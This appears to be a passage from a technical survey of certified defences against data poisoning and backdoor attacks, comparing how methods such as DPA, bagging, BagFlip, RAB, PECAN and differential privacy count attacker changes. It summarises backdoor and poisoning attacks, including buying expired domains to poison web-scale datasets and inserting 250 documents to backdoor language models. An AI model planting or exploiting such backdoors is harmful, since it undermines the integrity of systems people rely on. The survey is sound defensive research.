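RAB does not cover insertions or deletions, because its distance is defined only between sets of the same size. Weber and colleagues acknowledge that it does not cover label flips either. This is a serious gap, because backdoor attackers often relabel the images they add a trigger to. The certificate compares training on the altered images with training on the clean ones, using the attacker's labels in both cases. It can therefore show that the trigger made no difference even when the false labels did.

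### BagFlip: counting changed features

*BagFlip* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2022) limits the attacker to modifying up to r training points and changing up to s values in each, where the label counts as one of the values. It also covers an attacker who can change only features and one who can change only labels.

BagFlip sorts feature values into a fixed number of categories, draws random subsamples of the training set, as in bagging, and then randomly changes some of the features and labels in each. Moving a feature value from one category to another counts as one change, however large the move.

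The noise helps most when s is small. With subsamples of 100 images from MNIST and an 80% chance of keeping each pixel, Zhang and colleagues obtained these certified accuracies:

| Attacker may change | Share of training images modified | Plain bagging | BagFlip |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel per image | 0.5% | 66.84% | 73.94% |
| One pixel per image | 1.0% | 0% | 46.20% |
| One pixel per image | 2.0% | 0% | 24.23% |
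| Any number of pixels | 0.53% | 61.46% | 39.21% |

Plain bagging fails when 1% of the training images are modified because about 63% of the subsamples then contain a modified image, and its proof counts every such subsample as lost. BagFlip's proof also uses the chance that random noise hides the change. But the noise lowers accuracy when there is no attack from 94.54% to 90.72%, which is why plain bagging does better against unlimited changes.

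The benefit disappears quickly as s grows. At s = 8, or about 1% of an image's pixels, BagFlip's certified accuracy on MNIST is almost the same as with no limit on s. Plain bagging does better at that point. BagFlip also does not cover insertions or deletions.

### Partitioning features instead of rows

DPA divides the training images among its base classifiers. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2024), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, divide the pixel positions instead, so each base classifier uses every training image but only some of its pixels. The certificate counts corrupted features, which for images are pixel positions. A corrupted position affects only the classifier that uses it, however many images the attacker alters there.

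This protects well against an attacker who controls one sensor or one column of a database, but poorly against one who replaces or inserts a single complete row, since that row can affect every base classifier. A false label can also affect every base classifier if they all train on the same labels, so the certificate for features has to assume that the labels are clean.

Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2023) note in *PECAN* that feature partitioning cannot handle backdoor attacks that vary the position of the trigger. A four-pixel patch in the same corner of every image corrupts four features, but one that moves from image to image can corrupt hundreds.

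The next table shows five changes to the MNIST training set, each measured in four ways. Pixel values run from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/255, and any change to a pixel's value counts as a changed feature.

| Change | Edit count | Euclidean distance over the set | Most features changed in one image | Pixel positions changed anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel, one grey level, in one image | 1 | 0.004 | 1 | 1 |
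| Four pixels from black to white in one image | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| All pixels from black to white in one image | 1 | 28 | 784 | 784 |
| The same pixel, one grey level, in all 60,000 images | 60,000 | 0.96 | 1 | 1 |
| A different pixel from black to white in each of 784 images | 784 | 28 | 1 | 784 |

No two columns rank the changes in the same order. A large radius in one unit can therefore give little protection against an attack whose changes are small in that unit but large in the others.

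### Following the training run

Some certificates come from analysing the training process, without noise or voting. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin and colleagues, 2025) extends to neural networks the kind of range calculation that Antidote uses for decision trees. A network learns by adjusting its parameters in small steps, each based on a batch of training points. The calculation keeps a range for every parameter and widens it at each step to allow for the worst permitted changes to the batch. If every set of parameters within the final ranges gives the same label, the prediction is certified.

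Sosnin and colleagues consider both limited and unlimited changes to features and labels. A limit on how far a point may move cannot apply to an insertion, because an inserted point has no original position. If changes are unlimited, the calculation needs some other cap on each point's influence, such as a limit on its effect on a training step. Even then, a certificate that covers a replacement within one batch does not by itself cover an insertion that pushes later points into different batches.

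*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* turns the attack and the training steps into an optimisation problem and looks for the worst permitted attack. It covers modifications but not insertions, because every poisoned point has to replace an original.

### Four separate limits

Rose and Oprea combine several of these ideas in one framework. An attack has to stay within four limits:

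- the number of training points changed, m
- the distance that the features of each changed point may move, ε_f
- the change to each of their labels, ε_l
- the distance that the features of the test input may move, ε_te

The defender chooses how to measure distance. The Euclidean distance is one option, and the largest change to any single pixel is another.

Most certificates fix all but one of these limits and report the largest safe value of the remaining one. Rose and Oprea instead define a robustness region, the set of all combinations of the four limits for which the prediction stays the same. If a combination is in the region, so is every combination with smaller limits. But two combinations can both be in the region without either implying the other, as the following example shows.

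Suppose the defender draws subsamples of 100 images from a training set of 60,000, adds Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 to the pixels, and trains a classifier on each noisy subsample. An attacker moves 600 images by up to ε_f each, in Euclidean distance, and leaves the labels and the test input alone. A subsample contains one poisoned image on average. If it contains s of them, the distance between the clean and the poisoned subsample is at most ε_f√s, and the attack can change any label's vote share by at most

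2Φ(ε_f√s / 2σ) − 1,

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations back into a share. Averaging this over the possible values of s gives a limit for the whole vote:

| Limit on how far each image may move | Largest possible change in a label's vote share |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29% |
| 1 | 48% |
| 2 | 62% |
| Unlimited | 63% |

As in bagging, the winner's lead can shrink by twice this share, so a lead of 60 percentage points survives if an attacker moves 600 images by 0.5 each. The ordinary bagging formula shows that the lead also survives if the attacker instead replaces 213 images completely. Neither guarantee implies the other, and a single radius could express only one of them. These figures use the simplest version of Rose and Oprea's calculation. Their full method compares the noisy training sets in more detail and can certify more.

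The table also helps explain one of the paper's main results. On MNIST with σ = 0.5, limiting each image's movement to 1 gave substantially larger certified radii than plain bagging, but a limit of 2 gave almost no benefit. A movement of 2 is four standard deviations of the noise, so the noisy versions of the clean and altered images hardly overlap. The proof then needs nearly the same worst-case assumption as bagging for a subsample that contains a poisoned image.

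A distance of 2 is a fairly small change to an image. An attacker can reach it by turning four black pixels white, or by changing every pixel by 0.07, about 18 of the 255 grey levels. Adding more noise would help with larger changes but make the images harder to classify. Rose and Oprea conclude that plain bagging is the better choice when the noise would have to be very strong.

Adding noise to the labels harms training even more, because each training point has many pixels but only one label. In Rose and Oprea's experiments, label noise improved on plain bagging only for datasets with two classes.

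The comparison with RAB uses MNIST-17, the 13,007 training images of the digits 1 and 7. The attacker may move each poisoned image and the test input by up to 1, but may not change labels. RAB has no useful certified accuracy once the attacker can poison more than 0.5% of the training set, while Rose and Oprea's method certifies over 45% of test images when the attacker can poison 2%.

This gap comes mainly from subsampling. Two per cent of the training set is 260 images, and moving each by 1 moves the whole set a distance of √260, or about 16, all of which RAB has to cover. A random subsample of 100 images would contain only two of the moved images on average, at a combined distance of about 1.4, which takes much less noise to cover.

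Rose and Oprea's exclusion of insertions and deletions may matter less to the defender than it seems to. Jia and colleagues' bagging theorem holds for any base learning algorithm, including one that adds noise to its data before training. A defender could therefore use the same noisy ensemble's vote shares in their formulas for insertion and deletion. The resulting limits would apply to an unchanged test input, and the noise would not improve them. These limits follow from the bagging theorem, but Rose and Oprea do not report them.

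### When the attacker also changes the test input

A certificate for changes to the training set does not say how much a backdoor attacker can also do by changing the test input.

Zhang and colleagues designed PECAN to cover both changes. They argue that DPA does not protect against backdoors, and report breaking it with two known attacks, BadNets and XBA. BadNets places patches on inputs, and XBA alters important features of software to mislead malware detectors. But Wang and Feizi argue that defences like DPA do cover backdoor attacks, provided the trigger would not work without poisoned training data.

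Let D be the clean training set, D′ the poisoned one, x the clean test input and x + t the same input with the trigger. A complete guarantee has two steps:

h(D′, x + t) = h(D, x + t) = h(D, x).

DPA can prove the first equality because its theorem holds for any test input, including x + t. If the votes on x + t give a radius at least as large as the symmetric difference between D and D′, the poisoning did not change the prediction for the triggered input. DPA proves nothing about the second equality, that the trigger has no effect on a model trained on clean data. Wang and Feizi assume the second equality, whereas PECAN is designed to prove both equalities.

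The two claims are therefore compatible. An attack can defeat DPA without contradicting its theorem if the attacker poisons more points than the radius allows, or if the trigger works without poisoning. For example, if the training data was clean and the earlier vote was 34 to 15 for "dog" over "cat", a trigger that makes 12 of the "dog" classifiers vote "cat" changes the count to 22 to 27. DPA then predicts "cat" with a certified radius of 2. That certificate is valid, but it only shows that poisoning did not cause the mistake.

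The clean image's radius of 9 does not apply to the image with the trigger. To find out whether poisoning affected a triggered input, a defender has to calculate the radius from the votes on that input.

RAB's guarantee for backdoor attacks also covers only the first equality, since the same triggered input appears on both sides. BagFlip and Rose and Oprea's framework cover both by limiting how much the test input may change and adding noise to it. BagFlip uses the same limit s for the test input as for each training point, while Rose and Oprea's framework allows a different one.

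PECAN adds a check on the test input to partition aggregation. The defender trains one neural network on each part. For each network, a separate verification method then tries to prove that no trigger within a chosen limit can change its vote. The network abstains if the proof fails. With N₁ proven votes for the winner, N₂ for the runner-up and N₃ abstentions, the certified radius is

⌊(N₁ − N₂ − N₃ − t) / 2⌋,

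where t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. The formula subtracts the abstentions because, in the worst case, the trigger makes all those networks vote for the runner-up.

In the example above, suppose verification fails for six of the 34 "dog" networks and two of the 15 "cat" networks. That leaves 28 proven votes for "dog", 13 for "cat" and eight abstentions. The radius falls from 9 to 3, but it now covers the trigger as well as the poisoning. As in DPA, the radius is measured as a symmetric difference, so a radius of 3 covers three insertions but only one arbitrary modification. PECAN places no limit on how much the attacker changes each training point.

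Zhang and colleagues report that PECAN reduced the average success rate of the BadNets attack from 90.24% to 0.67%, and that of the XBA attack from 66.37% to 2.19%. PECAN also calculates certificates in seconds, whereas BagFlip takes hours. The defender has to choose a limit for the trigger in advance. A limit of zero gives the same radius as DPA, while a larger limit makes more networks abstain and can leave no protection against poisoning.

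## Differential privacy and its two definitions of neighbouring datasets

Bagging and RAB randomise the training data, but a learning algorithm can also be random itself, for example because it adds noise at every training step, so that each run produces a different model. Differential privacy limits how much one person's record can change the probabilities of these models. Researchers developed it to protect personal data. If a hospital's model would have been almost as likely without a given patient's record, the model reveals little about that patient. Differential privacy also limits how much an attacker who controls a few records can change these probabilities.

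A learner M is ε-differentially private if

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

for every pair of neighbouring training sets D and D′ and every set S of possible models. Neighbouring sets differ by one record. At ε = 0.5, changing one record can make an outcome at most 1.65 times as likely. Many practical learners satisfy only a weaker version, which adds a small constant δ to the right-hand side.

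### From privacy to a certificate

Let S be the set of all models that give a test input x a particular label. The inequality then limits how much one change can affect the probability of that label. If an attacker makes r changes, each one produces a neighbouring set, so together they can multiply or divide the probability by at most e^(rε). Researchers call this group privacy.

Suppose the defender predicts the label that the learner is most likely to give. Let p₁ be the probability of that label and p₂ the probability of the runner-up. After r changes, the winner's probability is at least e^(−rε) · p₁, and no other label's probability exceeds e^(rε) · p₂. The prediction therefore stays the same if

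p₁ > e^(2rε) · p₂.

The certified radius is the largest whole number below ln(p₁/p₂) / (2ε).

This certificate covers the most likely label, not the output of any single model. If p₁ is 0.9, one model in ten gives a different label even without an attack. As in bagging, the defender has to train many models and estimate the probabilities with a margin for error.

### One record added, or one record replaced

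*Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (2022) lists three common definitions of neighbouring datasets: one person's data is added or removed, one person's data is replaced, or either change is allowed. It notes that work on differential privacy "often glosses over this choice". The choice determines which changes the radius r of a poisoning certificate counts. If each person contributes one training point, a radius of r covers a symmetric difference of up to r under the first definition, up to r replacements between sets of equal size under the second, and an edit count of up to r under the third.

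A guarantee for additions and removals also covers replacements, but the guarantee is weaker. A replacement is one removal and one addition. Each changes a probability by a factor of at most e^ε, so together they change it by a factor of at most e^(2ε), and ε under the first definition gives at most 2ε under the second. The constant δ also grows, to (1 + e^ε) · δ for two steps by the general formula in *Beyond Membership* (2025), which is about 2.65δ at ε = 0.5.

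The conversion doesn't work the other way, so a guarantee stated only for replacement doesn't cover insertion or deletion. For example, a learner could ignore the contents of its training set and label everything "dog" if the number of records is even and "cat" if it is odd. Replacing records never changes its output, so it is perfectly private under the second definition, with ε = 0, but inserting or deleting a single record changes every prediction.

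Now suppose that p₁ = 0.9, p₂ = 0.05 and ε = 0.5. The ratio of the probabilities is 18, whose natural logarithm is 2.89, and 2ε is 1, so the radius is 2. What this covers depends on the definition for which ε is 0.5:

| Neighbouring sets differ by | Additions or removals covered | Replacements covered |
|---|---|---|
| One record added or removed | 2 | 1 |
| One record replaced | none | 2 |
| Either | 2 | 2 |

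The defender can get a slightly larger radius from the same guarantee. All labels other than the winner have a combined probability of 0.1, and three changes can raise this to at most e^1.5 × 0.1, or about 0.45. This leaves the winner with at least about 0.55, so the radius is 3. That covers three replacements under the second definition, but still only one under the first, plus one addition or removal.

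Papers on certification also differ in which definition they use. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) treats datasets as neighbours if their Hamming distance is 1, and describes differential privacy as a guarantee about "substituting individual data points". Readers therefore have to check which definition of neighbouring datasets a published ε uses before converting it into a poisoning radius.

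### A bound on the attacker's expected cost

*Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) uses differential privacy to limit an attacker's average success. It scores each trained model by how far it is from what the attacker wants, for example by the model's average loss on test points that carry the attacker's chosen labels. The attacker tries to minimise the expected score.

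If the cost is never negative and its expected value without an attack is J, then k changes can't reduce the expected cost below e^(−kε) · J. To cut it to 1/τ of its original value, the attacker must change at least ln(τ)/ε items, rounded up. At ε = 0.5, halving the expected cost takes at least two changes, and reducing it to a tenth takes at least five. No finite number of changes can reduce it to zero unless it was already zero. If δ is positive, a finite number might be enough.

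Ma and colleagues define neighbouring sets as sets that "differ by one item". Their attacker may add an item, remove one, or modify an item's features or label, and each counts as one change. The bound therefore needs an ε that holds for modifications as well as for additions and removals. If a defender has calculated ε only for additions and removals, each modification counts as two changes, and k modifications might reduce the cost to e^(−2kε) · J. Ma and colleagues tested only attacks that modify items, and these did less damage than the bound allows.

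A bound on expected cost nearly certifies a single prediction. If the cost is 1 when the model gives x its original label and 0 otherwise, the expected cost is p₁, and the theorem guarantees that it stays at or above e^(−kε) · p₁. To certify the prediction, the defender also needs an upper bound on the runner-up label's probability.

### Certificates for individual predictions

Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2023) give both limits in *Enhancing the Antidote*. Their general condition replaces the factor e^(rε) with any increasing function that bounds how much r changes can raise a probability, so it also works for versions of differential privacy that include a δ. They trained 1,000 models on MNIST and estimated the probability of each label from the models' votes.

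At each training step, DP-SGD includes each training point in the batch with a small probability q. For each point in the batch, it computes the gradient, which gives the adjustment to the model's parameters that would reduce the loss on that point. It shortens any gradient above a maximum length, sums the gradients, and adds Gaussian noise whose standard deviation is σ times that maximum.

Liu and colleagues say their certificate covers insertion, deletion and modification. They define both the attack and the neighbouring sets by symmetric difference, which they describe as the "minimum number of operations" that turns one set into the other. Their formula counts a modification as two operations, though their description could suggest one, so a radius of 80 covers only 40 modifications.

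The proof sketch for the main theorem considers only the addition of r points to a training set. Swapping the two sets in the comparison covers the removal of r points. When points are modified, neither set contains the other, so the proof needs an extra step, such as applying the guarantee once for the removals and again for the additions.

On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, Liu and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 52.21% at a radius of 80, compared with at most 27.23% for earlier methods. Those earlier methods include bagging, whose standard certificate counts a modification as one change. Even if every figure were correct, the comparison would hold for insertions and deletions but not for modifications.

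The figures also depend on a theorem that contains an error, as Saxena and colleagues (2026) show in *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*. Liu and colleagues account for r added points by raising the probability that a batch contains at least one of them from q to 1 − (1 − q)^r. But they leave the noise level at σ, even though several new gradients can shift the total further than one can. For example, when q is 1, every batch contains the whole training set, and their formula gives the same bound for a thousand added points as for one.

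The corrected theorem divides the noise level by r. This is safe but very cautious, because it treats a batch containing any of the r points as if it contained all of them. When 80 points are added to a training set of 60,000 and each batch has about 128 points, 16% of batches contain at least one added point, but only 1.3% contain two or more.

### Privacy profiles

Saxena and colleagues avoid this by using the probability of each possible number of changed points in a batch. They also replace the single pair of ε and δ with a privacy profile, which gives the smallest valid δ for each ε. Using the whole profile can give a much stronger certificate than using a single pair.

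Their certificate for DP-SGD measures an attack by additions plus removals. For a radius of R, it separately checks each of the R + 1 ways of splitting R into additions and removals. An attack that replaces m records corresponds to one of these cases, with m additions and m removals. A defender worried only about replacements could check that case alone and might certify slightly more than R/2 replacements.

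The gain would probably be tiny with their settings. Saxena and colleagues observe that, at their noise levels, DP-SGD behaves almost like ordinary Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ/q. Only the total number of additions and removals then matters. After T training steps, the prediction is stable for

R < σ / (2q√T) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

which has the same form as RAB's condition. On MNIST they use σ = 3, batches of about 128 and eight passes through the data, or 3,750 steps. With p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.05, the formula gives 33 additions or removals, but 16 replacements. Removing a record can take away a gradient of the maximum length, and adding its replacement can contribute one in the opposite direction, so the total can shift by twice that length.

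The same training has an ε of roughly 0.14 at δ = 0.00001. Applying group privacy to that one pair of ε and δ gives a radius of only 10. These radii are calculated from the approximation, and Saxena and colleagues do not report them.

They also work out a privacy profile for DPA. Their theorem allows up to R changes, where a deletion, an insertion or a substitution each counts as one, but the proof assumes that at most R parts of the training set change. A substitution that moves a point to another part changes two parts, so it counts as two towards R, as in Levine and Feizi's own certificate.

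### Batches of fixed size

The unit can also change inside the training algorithm. The calculations above assume Poisson subsampling, in which each record enters a batch independently, so an added record joins the others without displacing any. Some programs instead draw batches of a fixed size, so a record added to the training set replaces another in any batch it enters.

*Avoiding Pitfalls for Privacy Accounting of Subsampled Mechanisms under Composition* (2024) proves that, for additions and removals, fixed-size batches drawn without replacement need twice as much noise as Poisson subsampling. If a defender in the MNIST example drew fixed-size batches but calculated the radius for Poisson subsampling, they would claim a radius of 33 additions or removals when the correct figure is about 16. The radius for replacements would stay at about 16, because replacing a record does not change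 the size of a batch.

*Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (2018) studies cases in which one definition of neighbouring applies to the training set and another to the batch. Its usual method of proof fails for Poisson subsampling when neighbours differ by a replacement, and the bound it can still prove is, in its words, "quite cumbersome". Saxena and colleagues take their analysis of additions and removals from *Unified Mechanism-Specific Amplification by Subsampling and Group Privacy Amplification* (2024), which points out that one can treat a replaced record either as a deletion plus an insertion or as a single substitution.

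Defenders often face the same choice for the whole training set. If they know only a published ε and δ for additions and removals, they can cover replacements by applying the guarantee twice. If they know the details of the training run, *Beyond Membership* recommends calculating the privacy curve for replacements directly, because this gives significantly tighter guarantees than the general conversion.

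## How published radii get misread

Comparing two certified radii directly is fair only if both count the same changes in the same unit. Some authors mistakenly compare radii that don't meet this condition. Others give the correct unit, but a reader who looks only at the numbers can still draw the wrong conclusion.

### Does DPA have larger certificates than bagging?

In a footnote, Levine and Feizi describe Jia and colleagues' certificates for bagging as "not as large, in median" as DPA's on MNIST and CIFAR-10. DPA's medians measure symmetric difference, while bagging's radii count edits, and the footnote includes no conversion between the two.

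Jia and colleagues published curves but no median. Zhang and colleagues later reported MNIST results for plain bagging with 1,000 base classifiers and subsamples of 100 images, after sorting the pixel values into categories. Bagging certified 61.46% of test images when an attacker could replace 0.53% of the training images, or about 320. The largest possible radius with these settings, which requires a unanimous vote, is 393, so the median lies between about 320 and 393 replaced images.

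Each edit radius corresponds to a vote-share gap, and the corollaries for insertion and deletion turn that gap into the other two limits:

| Attack on MNIST | DPA, 3,000 parts | Bagging, subsamples of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Modifications | 254 | about 320 to 393 |
| Insertions | 509 | about 360 to 406 |
| Deletions | 509 | about 1,050 to 1,950 |

DPA has the larger median for insertions, and bagging has the larger median for modifications and deletions. The footnote's ranking matches the raw numbers, since 393 is less than 509, but it reverses for an attacker who modifies images. Levine and Feizi did not convert the numbers.

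On CIFAR-10, it is uncertain whether DPA or bagging certifies more modifications. DPA's median radius of 9 covers four modifications. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, the methods that use random subsamples certify less than 40% of test images at 10 changes, so bagging's median is below 10 changes. If it is 5 or more, bagging covers more modifications than DPA. With subsamples of 500, a gap in vote shares of just under 10 percentage points is enough for a prediction to survive five modifications.

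### Nine and 392 in one table

Levine and Feizi's summary table lists CIFAR-10 medians of 9 for DPA and 392 for SS-DPA, but the two numbers are in different units. The caption gives both units correctly, though a reader who skips it might conclude that SS-DPA is 44 times as strong as DPA.

That ratio is about right for label flips, because DPA's radius of 9 covers nine flips. However, only DPA gives a guarantee against an inserted or altered image, so no single ratio describes both cases.

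The two medians also come from different numbers of parts, SS-DPA's 392 from 1,000 and DPA's 9 from 50. With 50 parts, SS-DPA's median is 25, less than three times DPA's.

These medians also depend on ordinary accuracy, because Levine and Feizi compute them over all test images, including misclassified ones. DPA with 50 parts classifies 70.16% of the images correctly, so about 71% of those must reach a radius of 9 for the median to be 9. Mohgaonkar and colleagues use only correctly classified images, so their median of 173 flips with 1,000 parts is a different statistic from SS-DPA's 392.

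The introduction to the same paper describes half of the traffic-sign test images as robust to "176 label flips, or 20 general poisoning attacks". A reader could take this to mean 20 separate attacks, or 20 signs altered in any way. The radius is correct, but the results section states it more clearly as "20 poisoning insertions or deletions". That amounts to ten altered signs, because altering a sign counts as one deletion and one insertion.

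Levine and Feizi use the wrong unit when they describe RAB's largest certificate for the 13,007 images of ones and sevens as "2 pixels". The certificate is a Euclidean distance of 2, which can cover a slight change to one pixel in every training image.

### How two rival methods scored zero

Jia and colleagues compare their 91.1% certified accuracy at 100 edits with Rosenfeld and colleagues' random label flips and Ma and colleagues' bound from differential privacy. They report that both earlier methods have zero certified accuracy under "the same attack setting", even on the easier task of telling ones from sevens. Neither method originally gave a radius in edits for individual predictions, so Jia and colleagues had to adapt both.

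They extended the first method to flip pixels as well as labels, after reducing each pixel to black or white. The extended certificate counts F changed values anywhere in the training set. Since one modification can change all 784 pixels of an image and its label, they converted F to

⌊F / 785⌋ modified images.

This conversion is correct, but it meant the method would score zero against even a single modified image, whatever the data. Jia and colleagues estimated the votes from trained classifiers and flipped each value with probability 0.3. At that noise level, even a unanimous vote among 1,000 classifiers certifies fewer than ten changed values, while covering one modified image requires certifying 785.

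The zero says nothing about label flips, against which Rosenfeld and colleagues' original method certified 89.2% accuracy at 100 flips on the same digits.

For the second method, Jia and colleagues used Ma and colleagues' lower bound on expected accuracy. With ε = 0.3 and δ ignored, the bound is 74% of the original accuracy after one change, 22% after five and about 0.00003% after 50. The comparison plots this bound alongside bagging's certified accuracy, but the bound applies to the average accuracy of randomly trained models, while certified accuracy is the share of test images whose individual predictions are correct and certified.

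Certifying individual predictions from the same ε would not have changed the ranking. Even if 98% of training runs gave the winning label and 2% the runner-up, the certified radius would be only 6. Jia and colleagues certify 96.95% of test images at 50 edits, using subsamples of 50. Bagging is clearly better against 50 arbitrary changes, but the rivals' zeros don't show how they perform against smaller attacks or against label flips alone.

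Jia and colleagues treat the ε of 0.3 as covering insertions, deletions and modifications, but don't state which definition of neighbouring datasets they used. If the ε covers only insertions and deletions, the bound for modifications is even lower.

### Plain and hash bagging under one budget

Chen and colleagues compare hash bagging with plain bagging, whose random subsamples stay fixed. Their table captions define the attacker's budget as insertions plus deletions plus twice the modifications, but their optimisation problem for plain bagging limits only the number of modifications. A budget of 2 could therefore mean one modified point, by the captions' definition, or two, by the optimisation problem's.

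The results suggest that a budget of 2 means two modified records. The experiment on Bank, a dataset of telemarketing records, used 20 base classifiers, each trained on a subsample of 5% of the data. Plain bagging certified 3,917 of 10,000 predictions at a budget of 1 and none at a budget of 2. To overturn a unanimous prediction, one modified record would have to appear in at least half of the 20 subsamples. The average record appears in one, and even the most frequent probably appear in only six or seven. Two of the most frequent records could together reach more than half, which would explain why no predictions were certified at a budget of 2.

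This reasoning assumes that some predictions are unanimous or nearly so. That is likely, because hash bagging on the same data still certified 289 predictions when the attacker could change ten of the 20 votes.

The plain rows therefore seem to allow twice as many modifications as the hash rows at the same budget. For one modification, plain bagging's figure is 3,917, at a budget of 1, and hash bagging's is 9,009, at a budget of 2, so hash bagging still does much better. For deletions, the budgets match if deleting a record affects only the subsamples that contain it.

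The tables also include Jia and colleagues' certificate, whose radius is a number of edits. On Fashion-MNIST with 50 classifiers, it certifies 5,214 predictions at a budget of 10 and none at 12.5. With these settings, the formula for bagging allows at most 10 edits, so the row apparently compares the number of edits directly with the budget.

Comparing the two certificates at a budget of 10 is valid, because an edit radius of 10 also covers a symmetric difference of 10. But the comparison obscures that Jia and colleagues' 5,214 predictions survive ten modifications, whereas hash bagging's figure at the same budget covers only five. Covering ten modifications takes a hash bagging budget of 20, where the figure is 7,051. Hash bagging again leads, although Jia and colleagues' certificate is at a disadvantage here because it needs far more than 50 classifiers to estimate the vote shares well.

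### Percentages and distances in the BagFlip comparisons

Zhang and colleagues compare BagFlip with FeatFlip, an earlier defence that adds random noise to features and labels. On images of the digits 1 and 7, when the attacker can modify 0.5% of the training set by changing one value per example, the least noisy version of BagFlip certifies 60% of test images, while FeatFlip certifies none.

FeatFlip's result comes from a training set of 100 images, because its calculation needs too much memory for larger sets. In a set that size, 0.5% is half an image, so the zero means FeatFlip could not certify any prediction against one modified image. If BagFlip's 0.5% refers to the full training set of 13,007, it is 65 images. Zhang and colleagues mention the small training set in the text, but the table shows only percentages.

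The BagFlip paper compares its method with RAB by assuming one changed pixel per image, and wrongly states that the two methods' sets of allowed changes are "the same" because pixel values lie between 0 and 1. Changing one pixel moves an image by a Euclidean distance of at most 1, so RAB's limit of 1 covers every such change. But that limit also covers brightening all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by nine grey levels, which BagFlip's limit of one pixel excludes.

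RAB has to protect against many more changes than BagFlip does. On images of the digits 0 and 1, with 1.5% of the training set modified, BagFlip certifies up to 96.5% of test images and RAB certifies none. This is good evidence that BagFlip handles one-pixel changes better, but it does not show which defence is better against small changes spread over a whole image.

Zhang and colleagues do not compare BagFlip's radii with DPA's in their main experiments, so they need no conversion there. They describe DPA's hash function as "secret", which could mislead a reader about the guarantee, because DPA's theorem holds for any fixed hash function, even one the attacker knows. PECAN and DPA use the same unit, so their radii can be compared directly, whereas Liu and colleagues' comparison with bagging requires a conversion.

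### Three published attacks

To find out whether a certificate covers a real attack, a defender has to check which changes the attack makes, then count them in the certificate's unit. The table does this for four CIFAR-10 certificates. The first three rows show the radius certified for about half of the test images, and the last shows the largest radius that a unanimous vote of 1,000 classifiers can certify.

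| Certificate | Radius in its own unit | Images inserted | Images altered | Labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA, 50 parts | 9 (symmetric difference) | 9 | 4 | 9 |
| SS-DPA, 1,000 parts | 392 (label flips) | none | none | 392 |
| Rosenfeld and colleagues | 175 (label flips) | none | none | 175 |
| Bagging, subsamples of 500 | at most 65 (edit count) | at most 67 | at most 65 | at most 65 |

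Jha and colleagues' backdoor flips 1,000 CIFAR-10 labels and leaves the images unchanged. All four certificates cover label flips, but none covers as many as 1,000. Mohgaonkar and colleagues' certificate for a single model covers 1,000 flips for some test images, provided that the attacker cannot change the features. Because the attack is a backdoor, the relevant radius is the one for the test image with the trigger.

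**Altered images with unchanged labels.** *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* estimates that an attacker could have replaced 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million captioned images, by buying $60 worth of expired domains. The same share of CIFAR-10 would be five images. Label-flip certificates do not apply to this attack, however large their radii, because the labels stay the same. DPA counts each altered image as one removal and one insertion, so five altered images make a symmetric difference of 10, just above the median radius of 9. DPA still certifies about 46% of test images at that size. Bagging counts the five images as five edits and certifies a prediction against the attack wherever the gap in vote shares is wide enough.

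RAB and the other certificates that limit how much each image may change would help only if the new images were very close to the old ones, and an attacker who owns the domain doesn't need to keep them close.

Souly and colleagues' attack on language models inserts 250 documents into the training text. The insertion count and the symmetric difference are both 250, so no conversion is necessary. Partition aggregation would need a lead of about 500 votes to certify a single generated token against this attack. That would require at least 500 language models, each trained on at most 0.2% of the text. Ghitu and Wicker's example of a guarantee covers at most 249 inputs, one fewer than the attack inserts.

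### What a report should state

Anyone who publishes a certified radius should list the changes the attacker may make, any limit on how far a point may move, and any data the proof assumes to be clean. The unit should appear next to the number in both the abstract and table captions. "Nine insertions or deletions in total" is much harder to misread than "nine poisoned samples". A percentage should come with the size of the training set.

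The report should also state which dataset the votes come from. Chen and colleagues train only on clean data and call this common practice for certified defences. Zhang and colleagues do the same except in their comparison with RAB, where they follow Weber and colleagues and train on data that already contains a backdoor.

An attack can lower the radius that a defender calculates afterwards. Suppose the clean vote is 34 to 15, with a DPA radius of 9, and the attacker inserts six images. The prediction can't change, but the vote may now be 28 to 21, which gives a radius of 3. The clean set is six deletions away, outside that radius, so a defender who has only the poisoned set cannot prove that the prediction is the same as before.

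Finally, authors who compare defences should convert the radii for a named attack and show how they did it. DPA's result on CIFAR-10 could read as follows:

DPA with 50 parts correctly classifies at least half of the CIFAR-10 test images after any nine insertions into or deletions from the clean training set of 50,000 images. Modifying an image counts as one deletion and one insertion, so the same radius covers four modifications. But it covers nine label flips, because the hash function ignores labels.

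A report on bagging would also need the probability that the sampling has overstated a radius.
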